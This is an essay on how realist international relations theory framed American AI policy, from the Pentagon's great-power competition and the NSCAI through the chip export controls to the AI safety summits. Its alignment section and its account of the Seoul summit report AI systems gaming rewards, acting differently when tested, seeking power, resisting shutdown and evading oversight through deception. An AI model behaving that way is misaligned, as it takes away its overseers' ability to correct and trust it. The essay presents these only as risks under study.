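# How realist international relations thinking shaped the framing of AI policy

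## The basic ideas of realism, arms control and AI alignment

Realism is a family of international relations theories holding that states must look after their own power and security because no higher authority will protect them. Realists trace the idea to Thucydides, but its modern academic form developed in the twentieth century, mainly in the United States. Since the late 2010s, officials, think tanks and technology executives have brought much of realism's vocabulary into AI policy, speaking of great-power competition, the balance of power and an arms race between the United States and China. Scholars also draw on these ideas. Bode's review of the field's research on AI, *AI Technologies and International Relations*, found that the balance of power was one of four main themes and that most work on those themes relied on well-established concepts.

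Talk of competition in Washington usually assumes that the United States is safer the further ahead it is. Realist scholars disagree about exactly that.

### Anarchy, power and relative gains

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the most influential version of realism in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He started from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. A state under attack has no police to call, so each state must see to its own survival, whatever its form of government and however peaceful its leaders. Waltz called this self-help. On this account, rivalry comes from the position states are in, so replacing bad rulers with good ones would not end it.

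Waltz expected states in this position to balance, either by building up their own strength or by allying with others against the strongest state. A balance of power is a distribution of power in which no state can dominate the others, and the term also covers states' efforts to maintain it. A balance can form without any government aiming for one, much as market prices form without traders aiming for them.

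Anarchy also makes states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their rivals. Suppose a trade deal would make one country richer by three billion dollars and its rival by six billion. The first country may refuse the deal, even though both would benefit, if it fears that its rival will spend the extra three billion on weapons.

Realists disagree about how much power a state should want. Waltz argued that it should want enough to be secure, because a state that reaches for much more frightens its neighbours into combining against it and may end up less safe. Scholars now call this view defensive realism. John Mearsheimer made the case for the opposing view, offensive realism, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). In his view, no state can be sure of another's intentions, now or in twenty years, or calculate how much power will be enough, so the safest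 course is to gain as much as possible, ideally enough to dominate its own region.

Defensive and offensive realism share premises but recommend different policies, and the line between them blurs when people apply them to AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of racing to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive work), Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that advocates of an American race argue that the United States must get there first to stop an adversary from doing so. These advocates seek security, but their policy is primacy (gaining and keeping a lead over every rival), which is closer to what Mearsheimer's theory predicts than to what Waltz's would advise.

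### The security dilemma

John Herz, a German-born American scholar, named the security dilemma in 1950. States that want only to be safe acquire power to protect themselves, their neighbours feel less safe and do the same, and the result is a contest nobody wanted. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the fullest analysis and contrasts the dilemma with personal safety. A person can put bars on the windows and avoid dark streets without alarming the neighbours, but states seldom have that option. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. British leaders recognised the threat from Germany's new fleet but often overlooked that their own navy threatened other countries too.

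Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of offence, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race settles down. If striking first brings victory, a frightened state has reason to do so. Beliefs about which side has the advantage matter as much as the facts. In 1914 most European leaders thought that the attacker would win quickly, so both sides hurried to move first, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

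The other condition is whether offensive and defensive preparations look different. If they do, a state can arm for defence and its neighbours can see that it is doing so. Otherwise, they may interpret any precaution as preparation for an attack. The dilemma is worst when offence has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

However, Montgomery (2006) later argued in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a strong defensive advantage can make it harder for a peaceful state to prove that it is peaceful. When defence has the advantage, both aggressive and peaceful states will build defences, so building them reveals little about their intentions, and only a large concession would be convincing.

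AI is a difficult case on both counts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect warnings that it could favour attackers, for instance by helping them design biological weapons or find an enemy's missile submarines. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to keep nuclear deterrents safe even from very advanced AI. There is less dispute that rivals would struggle to read each other's preparations. They can count planes and missiles, but estimates of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong, and the same model may serve a hospital or an army.

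### Two games

Game theory makes the logic exact. Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI programmes or to race. If both restrain, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and take risks but neither gets ahead. If only one races, the restrained side gets 0. The payoff to the state that races alone determines which kind of game they are playing.

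| A state's own payoff | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It races (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |
| It races (assurance game) | 3 | 2 |

If two rival states both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0), so both race and get 2, although both could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back do not help, since each state would gain by breaking its own.

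If the lone racer's payoff falls to 3, perhaps because the lead is worth less than it seemed, a state that expects restraint now prefers to restrain (4 against 3), while one that expects a race still prefers to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Jervis uses its older name, the Stag Hunt, which comes from a story in Rousseau. Hunters who stay at their posts will share a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still race just because neither trusts the other enough.

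Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, the outcome scored 0 in the table, contributed most to the security dilemma. The assurance game supports this. If the 0 is raised to 1, so that falling behind is unpleasant but bearable, the confidence a state needs that its rival will cooperate drops from two-thirds to one-half. If it is lowered to −4, so that falling behind means subjugation, the state must be more than six-sevenths sure. Americans disagreed about how bad falling behind would be when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the country had enough of a safety margin to withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters believed that a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

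A concern for relative gains has a similar effect. Suppose each state subtracts from its own payoff some fraction of its rival's. In the assurance game, a state that races alone still gets 3, because its rival gets nothing, but mutual restraint now gives each state 4 minus that fraction of the rival's 4. Once the fraction exceeds one-quarter, mutual restraint is worth less than racing alone, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

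Repetition can instead favour restraint. When the states in a prisoner's dilemma meet repeatedly, each can threaten to race in every later round if the other races once. A state that races first then gains one point once but loses two points in every later round, so restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of another round always stays above one in three. A decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder could dominate all rivals, would remove this threat because the loser could not retaliate. This is one reason why the dispute over whether AI could confer such a lead matters so much. There is also a dispute over which game the states are in. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of the race itself, including loss of control, make it an assurance game.

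### Arms control between adversaries

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, describes arms control as an enlargement of military strategy, based on the recognition that potential enemies also have interests in common. It lists three: avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. The strategists who developed the idea around 1960 distinguished it from disarmament, though many people hear "arms control" as a softer name for the same thing. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), calls Schelling and Halperin's definition the most widely used.

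Under this definition, the size of an arsenal is secondary. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, observed that measures against surprise attack aimed to make each side's retaliatory forces more secure, since a side whose forces can survive a first strike does not need to fire in haste. A weapon that could devastate cities but not hit the enemy's missiles might even be the more stabilising kind, because it gave neither side a reason to strike first. Larsen (2002), in *An Introduction to Arms Control*, adds that an agreement can allow increases in some weapons if they make a crisis safer, and that it need not be a treaty. In 1991 and 1992, for example, Washington and Moscow made reciprocal nuclear cuts through parallel presidential announcements. Some advocates of disarmament regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause.

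Arms control is consistent with realism. The parties remain rivals with no authority over them, and each cooperates because it expects to be safer. The founders of the theory also dropped the older assumption that political tensions must ease first. They thought avoiding nuclear war was a strong enough common interest on its own. In game-theoretic terms, inspections raise each side's confidence that the other is showing restraint, and the prospect of early detection lowers what a side can hope to gain by racing alone.

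Realists still have a serious objection. Larsen acknowledges that arms control makes a country's safety depend partly on an adversary's good behaviour and opens the country's secrets to foreign inspectors. If the adversary cheats and gets away with it, the restrained side gets the payoff of 0. Offensive realists expect states to exploit such openings, so they put less faith in agreements than defensive realists do. Krepon quotes another early theorist, Donald Brennan, who sensibly held that the controls should remove more danger than they introduce.

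### Alignment and three kinds of AI risk

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. It is difficult because developers do not write a modern system's goals into it directly. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system earns a numerical reward for behaviour its trainers want. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The reward may be a poor measure of the real aim, and capable systems find unintended ways to collect it, in some cases knowingly breaking rules. The system may also behave well in training but differently in use, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training and nobody can see which ones the system has. Testing does not rule out these problems, because leading systems can often tell that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

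The worry grows as AI systems become more capable. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so one with the wrong goal may seek power and resist correction. Rendall and colleagues note that this resembles realist arguments about states. They foresee a security dilemma between people and machines, in which people fear that an AI system will gain the upper hand, the system anticipates a shutdown, and each has a reason to act first. How likely this is remains disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which forty per cent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

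In 2019, the AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed sorting AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks. The accident that matters most for international politics is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose, as when a government or a terrorist group uses AI to design a pathogen. The system does what its user wants, so better alignment offers no protection by itself and could make the system more dependable for an attacker. Loss of control can happen even to a well-meaning developer, if the system has goals that nobody chose. Structural harm comes from the situation that AI creates among the people and states using it, and it can occur even if every system works as intended and nobody means harm. For example, faster military AI could leave leaders too little time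 to think in a crisis.

Real cases often combine these. Katzke and Futerman argue that competition encourages states to shift effort from controlling AI to making it more capable. If so, a structural pressure would make loss of control more likely. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. For example, keeping chips from a hostile government may reduce misuse by that government, but it doesn't make one's own systems controllable.

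### Policy frames

A policy frame is a description that selects a problem, its cause and its remedy. It can do this purely by leaving things out, without making any false statements. Jervis reprints an example, a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three cases, in which only Britain built a line, only Russia did, or both did. Britain fared best by building, so the memorandum recommended it. Jervis points out that it never mentioned a fourth case, in which neither side built.

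The race frame describes AI development as a contest between states, chiefly the United States and China, that one of them will win. The problem is falling behind, the cause is the rival's effort, and the remedy is to move faster at home and put obstacles in the rival's way. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks studied a related, more warlike frame in 62 academic publications and selected policy documents. They found that securitisation, the process of coming to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures, largely drove the talk of an AI cold war, and they connect it with export controls on advanced chips and screening of foreign investment. They also report that some critics of the narrative accept that real security concerns lie behind part of it.

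## How great-power competition entered American AI policy

### The Pentagon and the events of 2017

American defence officials were talking about great-power competition before AI became one of its main subjects, and at least one of them took a definition from academic realism. In December 2015 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, called the return of great-power competition the most stressing challenge the country faced. Pellerin (2015) reported that, for planning purposes, Work used John Mearsheimer's definition of a great power as a state strong enough to give the leading power a hard fight in a full-scale conventional war, with nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. This definition is based on a state's capabilities, regardless of its form of government.

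Work was also the leading figure behind the Third Offset, which a RAND history (2021) describes as an attempt between 2014 and 2018 to use new technologies to offset Chinese and Russian military advances. These technologies included AI and autonomy, as Work explained in a 2016 speech covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry*. He assured the audience that the Pentagon was not trying to build Skynet, the hostile machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films. He also said that year that the purpose of the competition was deterrence, not preparation for war (Pellerin, 2016).

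The Trump administration made this emphasis official. In January 2018 Defence Secretary Jim Mattis announced that great-power competition, not terrorism, was now the main focus of national security, as Defense One (2018) reported. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) listed AI among the technologies for winning future wars. Its goals included keeping "favorable balances of power" and ensuring that the United States remained the world's pre-eminent military power. The Pentagon was using "balance" to describe continued American dominance, which is closer to primacy than to Waltz's balance, in which no state dominates.

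AI moved to the centre of this competition in 2017. That July, Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* at Harvard's Belfer Center. They wrote it for Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Allen and Chan argued that AI could transform national security as much as nuclear weapons and aircraft had, and looked for lessons in how the US government had managed those technologies. They proposed that the government preserve America's technological lead, support peaceful and commercial uses, and reduce the risk of catastrophe.

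In the same month China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a critical article from 2024, notes that the plan's targets included an AI industry worth one trillion renminbi and a system of AI laws and ethical norms. Many American analysts took the plan as a challenge. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined China's military use of AI. In the preface, Paul Scharre wrote that AI was "fast heating up as a key area of strategic competition", though he also noted that the United States had published its own AI research plan nine months before China's. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin declared that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and CNAS (2018) cited the remark alongside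 China's 2030 goal.

Little of this early writing was about superintelligence. Lawfare's *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017) discussed the dangers to military stability and set superintelligence aside as a relatively distant possibility. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine rather than with any particular weapon. Such a technology may strengthen a country over decades, but there is no obvious moment at which one side has won.

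The press was using a version of the race frame before the events of 2017. In *Mainframes* (2020), CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for descriptions of AI development as a contest. The articles came from Reuters, the journal Foreign Affairs and the defence news site Defense One. The number of articles with such language grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. After that, their number rose because AI coverage as a whole grew.

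The peak may partly reflect business reporting, because CSET's researchers counted any contest, including rivalry between companies and competition for talent. Three outlets are also a narrow sample, and the researchers called their findings provisional. Still, the result fits the Pentagon's chronology better than an account that begins with China's plan. The researchers also sorted the articles by purpose. Most used the language of competition to explain events, but a growing share used it to call for action or to criticise the frame. In the United States, the people who used it to call for action came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

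### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress brought those same circles together when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The competitive premise was in the statute, which told the commission to consider how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage" in AI (quoted in Klare, 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). Lawmakers also asked it to consider international cooperation, ethics and the risks of military use, according to NSCAI's *Preface*.

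Congress and the executive branch nominated fifteen commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work was vice-chair. Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google came from companies that sold computing services to the government and stood to gain from more federal spending. Chris Darby and Gilman Louie had each led In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture capital fund. Katharina McFarland had overseen purchasing at the Pentagon, and Mignon Clyburn had been a communications regulator. Steve Chien, Kenneth Ford, José-Marie Griffiths and William Mark came from universities and research institutes. The remaining member was Matheny, who had left IARPA and founded CSET.

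The commission published its final report in March 2021 and presented it as "a strategy for winning the AI era". Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that China was already a peer in many areas of AI and aimed to overtake the United States within a decade. They quoted Henry Kissinger, the statesman most closely associated with realism, on the dilemma that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least. They were happy to race alongside partners towards benefits such as vaccines, but they insisted on winning the part of the competition that was intensifying the rivalry with China. In the summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners cautioned that "the race for AI supremacy" was unlike the race to the Moon, but they still described it as a race.

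The commission wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Schmidt and Work described a $40 billion research request as a modest down payment, put the cost of reviving American chipmaking at perhaps $35 billion, and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They compared the effort with President Eisenhower's interstate highways, which cost $96 billion in today's money. The commission also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice-president, easier immigration for skilled workers, and armed forces ready to use AI by 2025.

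The chip recommendations mattered most for later policy. A single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. The commission wanted the United States to rebuild its own production and stay at least two generations ahead of China. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) explained why it chose to control hardware. AI algorithms were too widely available for export controls to work, but only a few countries made the machines needed to manufacture advanced chips, and none of the largest or most sophisticated makers was Chinese. The commission called such a point of control a chokepoint and advised the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse almost all licences to sell China the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

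They were more cautious about the chips themselves. They warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could substantially damage American industry and leave the country less competitive overall. For high-end AI chips, they proposed restricting sales for mass surveillance and having companies report what they sold to China. They intended export controls only to slow rivals, and treated investment at home as the main source of any lead.

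### Arms control inside a competitive strategy

NSCAI's chapter on autonomous weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, draws on a different tradition. It urges Washington to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. AI could still help with tasks such as early warning. The commissioners thought these promises could be stabilising even though nobody could verify them, because a country that trusted its rivals not to automate nuclear launch would have less reason to do so itself.

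They described an assurance game, though they called it a prisoner's dilemma, where trust would not help. Their argument works only if each side would prefer that nobody automates nuclear launch. That seems plausible, because a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake endangers its owner too.

The commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be "empty ones", in words that Klare quotes from the draft. They had put some faith in unverifiable promises about nuclear launch, but autonomous weapons offer a real military advantage, so a state has more to gain by cheating. Here the commission wanted verification first. It acknowledged that no technology could yet verify limits on AI weapons and asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to develop methods that would let one country show another that a weapon worked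 as intended without revealing how it operated.

The commission also proposed discussing AI in the existing security talks with Russia and opening an equivalent dialogue with China. Elsewhere in the *Blueprint for Action*, it advised keeping the China talks separate from a wider dialogue on science and technology, so that political quarrels would not disrupt them. Some of these ideas came from arms control specialists. Klare describes a meeting in November 2020 at which they asked the commission's representatives for human control of nuclear decisions and for talks with both rivals. He found all their recommendations in the report in some form. He was writing for the journal of the association that had organised the meeting, so he had some reason to see the meeting's influence. But the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 did commit the United States to keeping a human in the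 loop for nuclear decisions, and the commission had asked for such a commitment in that review.

### Think tanks, donors and officials

Much of the commission's evidence came from a small group of think tanks, and some of their staff soon moved into government. Matheny had founded CSET in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had grown out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many people worried about AI catastrophes. CSET specialised in detailed, data-heavy work on chips, talent and China's armed forces, which officials could use directly. The commission cited Khan's CSET brief *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* for its lithography proposal. The brief recommended export controls on chokepoints and described the security benefits of China's dependence on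 foreign chips. The introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) also cited Horowitz's article on the balance of power and a CSET study of automated cyberattacks by Ben Buchanan and colleagues.

In 2021 Matheny joined the Biden White House to work on technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra moved from CSET to the National Security Council, where he directed technology policy. Buchanan went to the White House science office and later became the president's special adviser on AI. They brought the idea of chokepoints into government, along with some of the arms control agenda. Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* quotes Chhabra, then in office, opposing any role for autonomous systems in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon and calling on all countries to agree.

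Matheny left in 2022 to lead RAND, which had developed much of America's nuclear strategy in the 1950s. Open Philanthropy also came to fund RAND's AI research. CNAS had other donors, including the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which Scharre thanked in a panel discussion published by CNAS (2021) for funding a report on confidence-building measures for AI. Schmidt used his own money to set up the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in 2021 to continue the commission's work. SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* opened with a letter from Kissinger and named six challenges that the United States "must win". SCSP's *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* (2023) called leadership in computing a national security imperative that "cannot be overstated".

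These links show how ideas and people reached government, but they do not mean that donors dictated a single view. CSET researchers wrote in *Mainframes* that talk of an AI arms race "obscures more than it reveals" and warned that it could lead great powers to neglect safety. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding had attacked zero-sum thinking about AI in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, shortly before Zwetsloot and Toner joined CSET. Someone can dislike the slogan of an arms race and still favour controls on a few machines, though that distinction is harder to make clear to the country subject to them.

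### From decisive strategic advantage to chokepoints

The idea that AI competition might have a winner came largely from outside foreign policy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depended on how far ahead the leading project is and how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If that transition takes days, a project a few months ahead finishes it before its nearest rival begins. If it takes decades, a lead of months matters little because rivals have time to copy, spy or recruit. The project could belong to a company or a government, and the AI system itself could end up with the advantage.

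Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a business consultancy, traces how this idea became part of the politics of chips in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). In his account, American policy drew on compute governance, which developed among people working on alignment, and on the foreign policy idea of chokepoint technologies. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, had drawn attention to computing power. Triolo argues that around 2021 and 2022, concern about anyone misusing advanced AI became concern about China in particular, and that former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department shaped both the controls and the thinking of Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Bostrom's concept then raised the stakes, because if the first country to build AGI could dominate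 all others, even a short lead would justify almost any sacrifice.

Triolo opposes the controls, and his account probably overstates the alignment community's part in their origin. Washington was already pressing the Netherlands in 2019 to block the sale of an advanced lithography machine to a Chinese chipmaker. In 2021 the commission argued for controls on the basis of defence applications and industrial leadership, neither of which depends on a theory of superintelligence. Bostrom's idea also had some connection to geopolitics, since his book considered whether America's brief nuclear monopoly had offered such an advantage. But Triolo has good evidence that opinion shifted. In 2017 Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that an American-Chinese race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By late 2024 he was arguing for limits on China's access to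 chips. The two ideas most likely began separately and reinforced each other once AGI looked close.

### The chip controls

Sullivan announced the change of policy on 16 September 2022, at a summit held by Schmidt's SCSP. He said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The commission had asked for a lead of at least two generations, but Sullivan named no size at which the lead would be large enough.

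Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department issued new export controls. Wilse-Samson explains in *High Technology Competition* that they banned sales of chipmaking equipment and advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to China. They also restricted Americans from supporting Chinese chip development and covered foreign products made with American technology. Allen (2023), who had co-written the Belfer study and was now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called that day a turning point in relations with China. The new controls applied to the country as a whole, whereas earlier ones had mostly depended on who would use a product and for what.

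The Swedish research institute ISDP (2023) connects the administration's approach to allies with the commission's advice. It also notes a June 2022 CSET finding that China's military had used American-designed AI chips. That finding helps explain why controls based on the end user no longer seemed adequate. But the administration went further than the commission had proposed, banning the best AI chips for every Chinese customer, not just those engaged in mass surveillance, and acting before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join. Triolo says both countries joined unwillingly.

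Under the first version of the export controls, Nvidia was still able to sell Chinese customers slightly slower chips. The Commerce Department found that these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS (2025). The department extended the controls to many more chips and chipmaking machines in October 2023 and again in December 2024 and January 2025.

The Biden administration completed its policy with two more documents. The first objective of its October 2024 national security memorandum was to lead the world in safe, secure and trustworthy AI, followed by using AI for national security and building international rules. A framework published with the memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from nuclear decisions. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 extended chip controls to most of the world. Eighteen close partners could buy chips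 freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them at all, and everyone else faced limits. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from getting computing power abroad that they could not import. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 but kept the aim of American dominance in its AI Action Plan that July.

### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, endorsed the most ambitious version of the race. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It asked for long-term government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX Rating", which gives a project first claim on scarce industrial supplies. The commission wanted America to acquire a particular system first, a narrower goal than that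 of the NSCAI, which had wanted the country to lead in a broad field of technology.

The commission offered little evidence for its ambitious proposal. Obsolete found that the 793-page report, which has 344 endnotes, mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending a race to build it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report gave no evidence for that. It also contained basic errors, such as referring to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calling OpenAI a model. Its definition of AGI required a system both to match or exceed people and to surpass the sharpest minds at every task, so it was unclear what would count as success.

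The article's point is about the burden of proof. It does not claim that China was not building AGI, which gaps in a public report could not prove. It compares the episode with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens. In a comment reproduced with the article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what America would do with its lead if it won by a year and an alarmed China started a crash programme of its own. The options Gwern listed ranged from hacking Chinese laboratories and bombing the mainland to doing nothing and enjoying the growth, and none seemed to be a workable plan. Much of the case for decisive strategic advantage also fails to explain how a lead would be used, although it has to be used before it confers any lasting security.

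### How realist was the Washington frame?

Some of this is recognisably realist. Work borrowed Mearsheimer's definition, and the Pentagon's 2018 strategy treated states as the principal actors in world politics. The chip controls also clearly reflect a concern for relative gains, since American companies gave up profitable sales so that China would lose more. Triolo puts the cost of disrupting the industry, in America and elsewhere, at hundreds of billions of dollars.

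The stated reasons for competing were ideological. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* lists China's achievements in AI research and business, then says "None of this would concern us from a national security perspective" if China were not an authoritarian state that threatened American interests. Schmidt and Work likewise called the AI contest "a values competition", and the Pentagon accused China and Russia of wanting a world that suited their authoritarian model. Structural realism, the kind that Waltz and Mearsheimer developed, does not distinguish between states by regime type, so Waltz would have expected concern whoever governed China.

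The difference affects whether bargaining with China seems worthwhile. If China's government is the cause of the rivalry, a lasting settlement may seem impossible until that government changes. A rivalry caused by the distribution of power would continue even if China were democratic, but bargains with the present government would be as reasonable as the arms agreements Washington made with Moscow.

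A realist could answer that the ideology is mostly for show. Mearsheimer has long argued that American leaders act on realist grounds but use liberal language because the public dislikes talk of power politics. Other realists leave some room for ideology. Stephen Walt holds that states balance against threats, which include hostile intentions as well as power. A government's character may be evidence of its intentions, and the commission's phrase about threatening American interests can be read as a judgment of this kind.

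Washington's actions are better evidence of its priorities than its language. The diffusion rule limited chip sales to India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, even though all four are democracies. The limits depended on how far Washington trusted each country to keep the chips out of Chinese hands, more than on whether it was a democracy.

The policy was more realist than its justification, though it followed only the offensive branch of realism. Mearsheimer argued in 2001 that the United States had a strong interest in slowing China's economic growth, and Sullivan's goal of an unlimited lead applied that advice to technology. Defensive realists would have worried more about how China would respond. China has since restricted exports of critical minerals, which Triolo counts among the drawbacks of the export controls. He also cites Huawei's attempt to rebuild the whole chip supply chain in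 China as a sign that Chinese firms are hard to slow. Waltz's theory predicts this sort of balancing when one state seeks a commanding lead.

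## From the safety summits to talks between Washington and Beijing

On 17 October 2023, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on chip exports to China. Two weeks later, American and Chinese officials met at Bletchley Park in England and signed the same warning about advanced AI. The two governments have continued, sometimes in the same week, to treat AI as both a shared danger and a contest between them.

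Four general AI summits have produced texts that differ in who signed them and how much they cover loss of control.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | General warning |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Specific warning |
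| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed | No mention |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Signed | Signed | No mention |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the first summit to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Vice-President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo represented the United States, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China. The heads of several AI companies also attended. In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but they did not promise to limit anything. They thought the harm could be catastrophic, partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

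Sunak's invitation to China divided his party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, asked him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Sunak replied that there could be no serious strategy "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". Both accepted that China was a rival, but they disagreed about whether rivals should discuss accidents with each other.

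Britain did some of both. Chinese officials took part on the first day. On the second, a smaller group of like-minded governments, without China, agreed with the companies that states would help test new models before release. There was a reasonable case for leaving China out, since close testing can reveal how to attack a model or how an army could use it. But its exclusion meant that the summit's most practical measure covered only one side of the rivalry.

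Britain and South Korea hosted the follow-up summit in Seoul, where ministers were much more specific about loss of control. They described severe risks from a system's capacity or tendency "to evade human oversight, including through safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception", and from systems that copy and adapt themselves without permission. China's government did not sign, but one Chinese company, Zhipu AI of Beijing, joined fifteen others, including the leading American ones, in a related commitment. They promised to define intolerable levels of risk and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Although the companies chose their own thresholds and nobody could enforce the promise, competitors on both sides of the rivalry had accepted a rule about when to stop.

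### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the next meeting, called the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to attract investment, and the final statement dealt with open access, jobs, energy use and inclusion. The statement did not mention loss of control, although an international group of scientists led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio had discussed it at length in a report published less than two weeks earlier.

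JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He said the United States was ahead and planned to stay there. He warned European governments that heavy regulation could kill the industry, and that technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes would chain them to a master. Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice-premier, also attended the summit.

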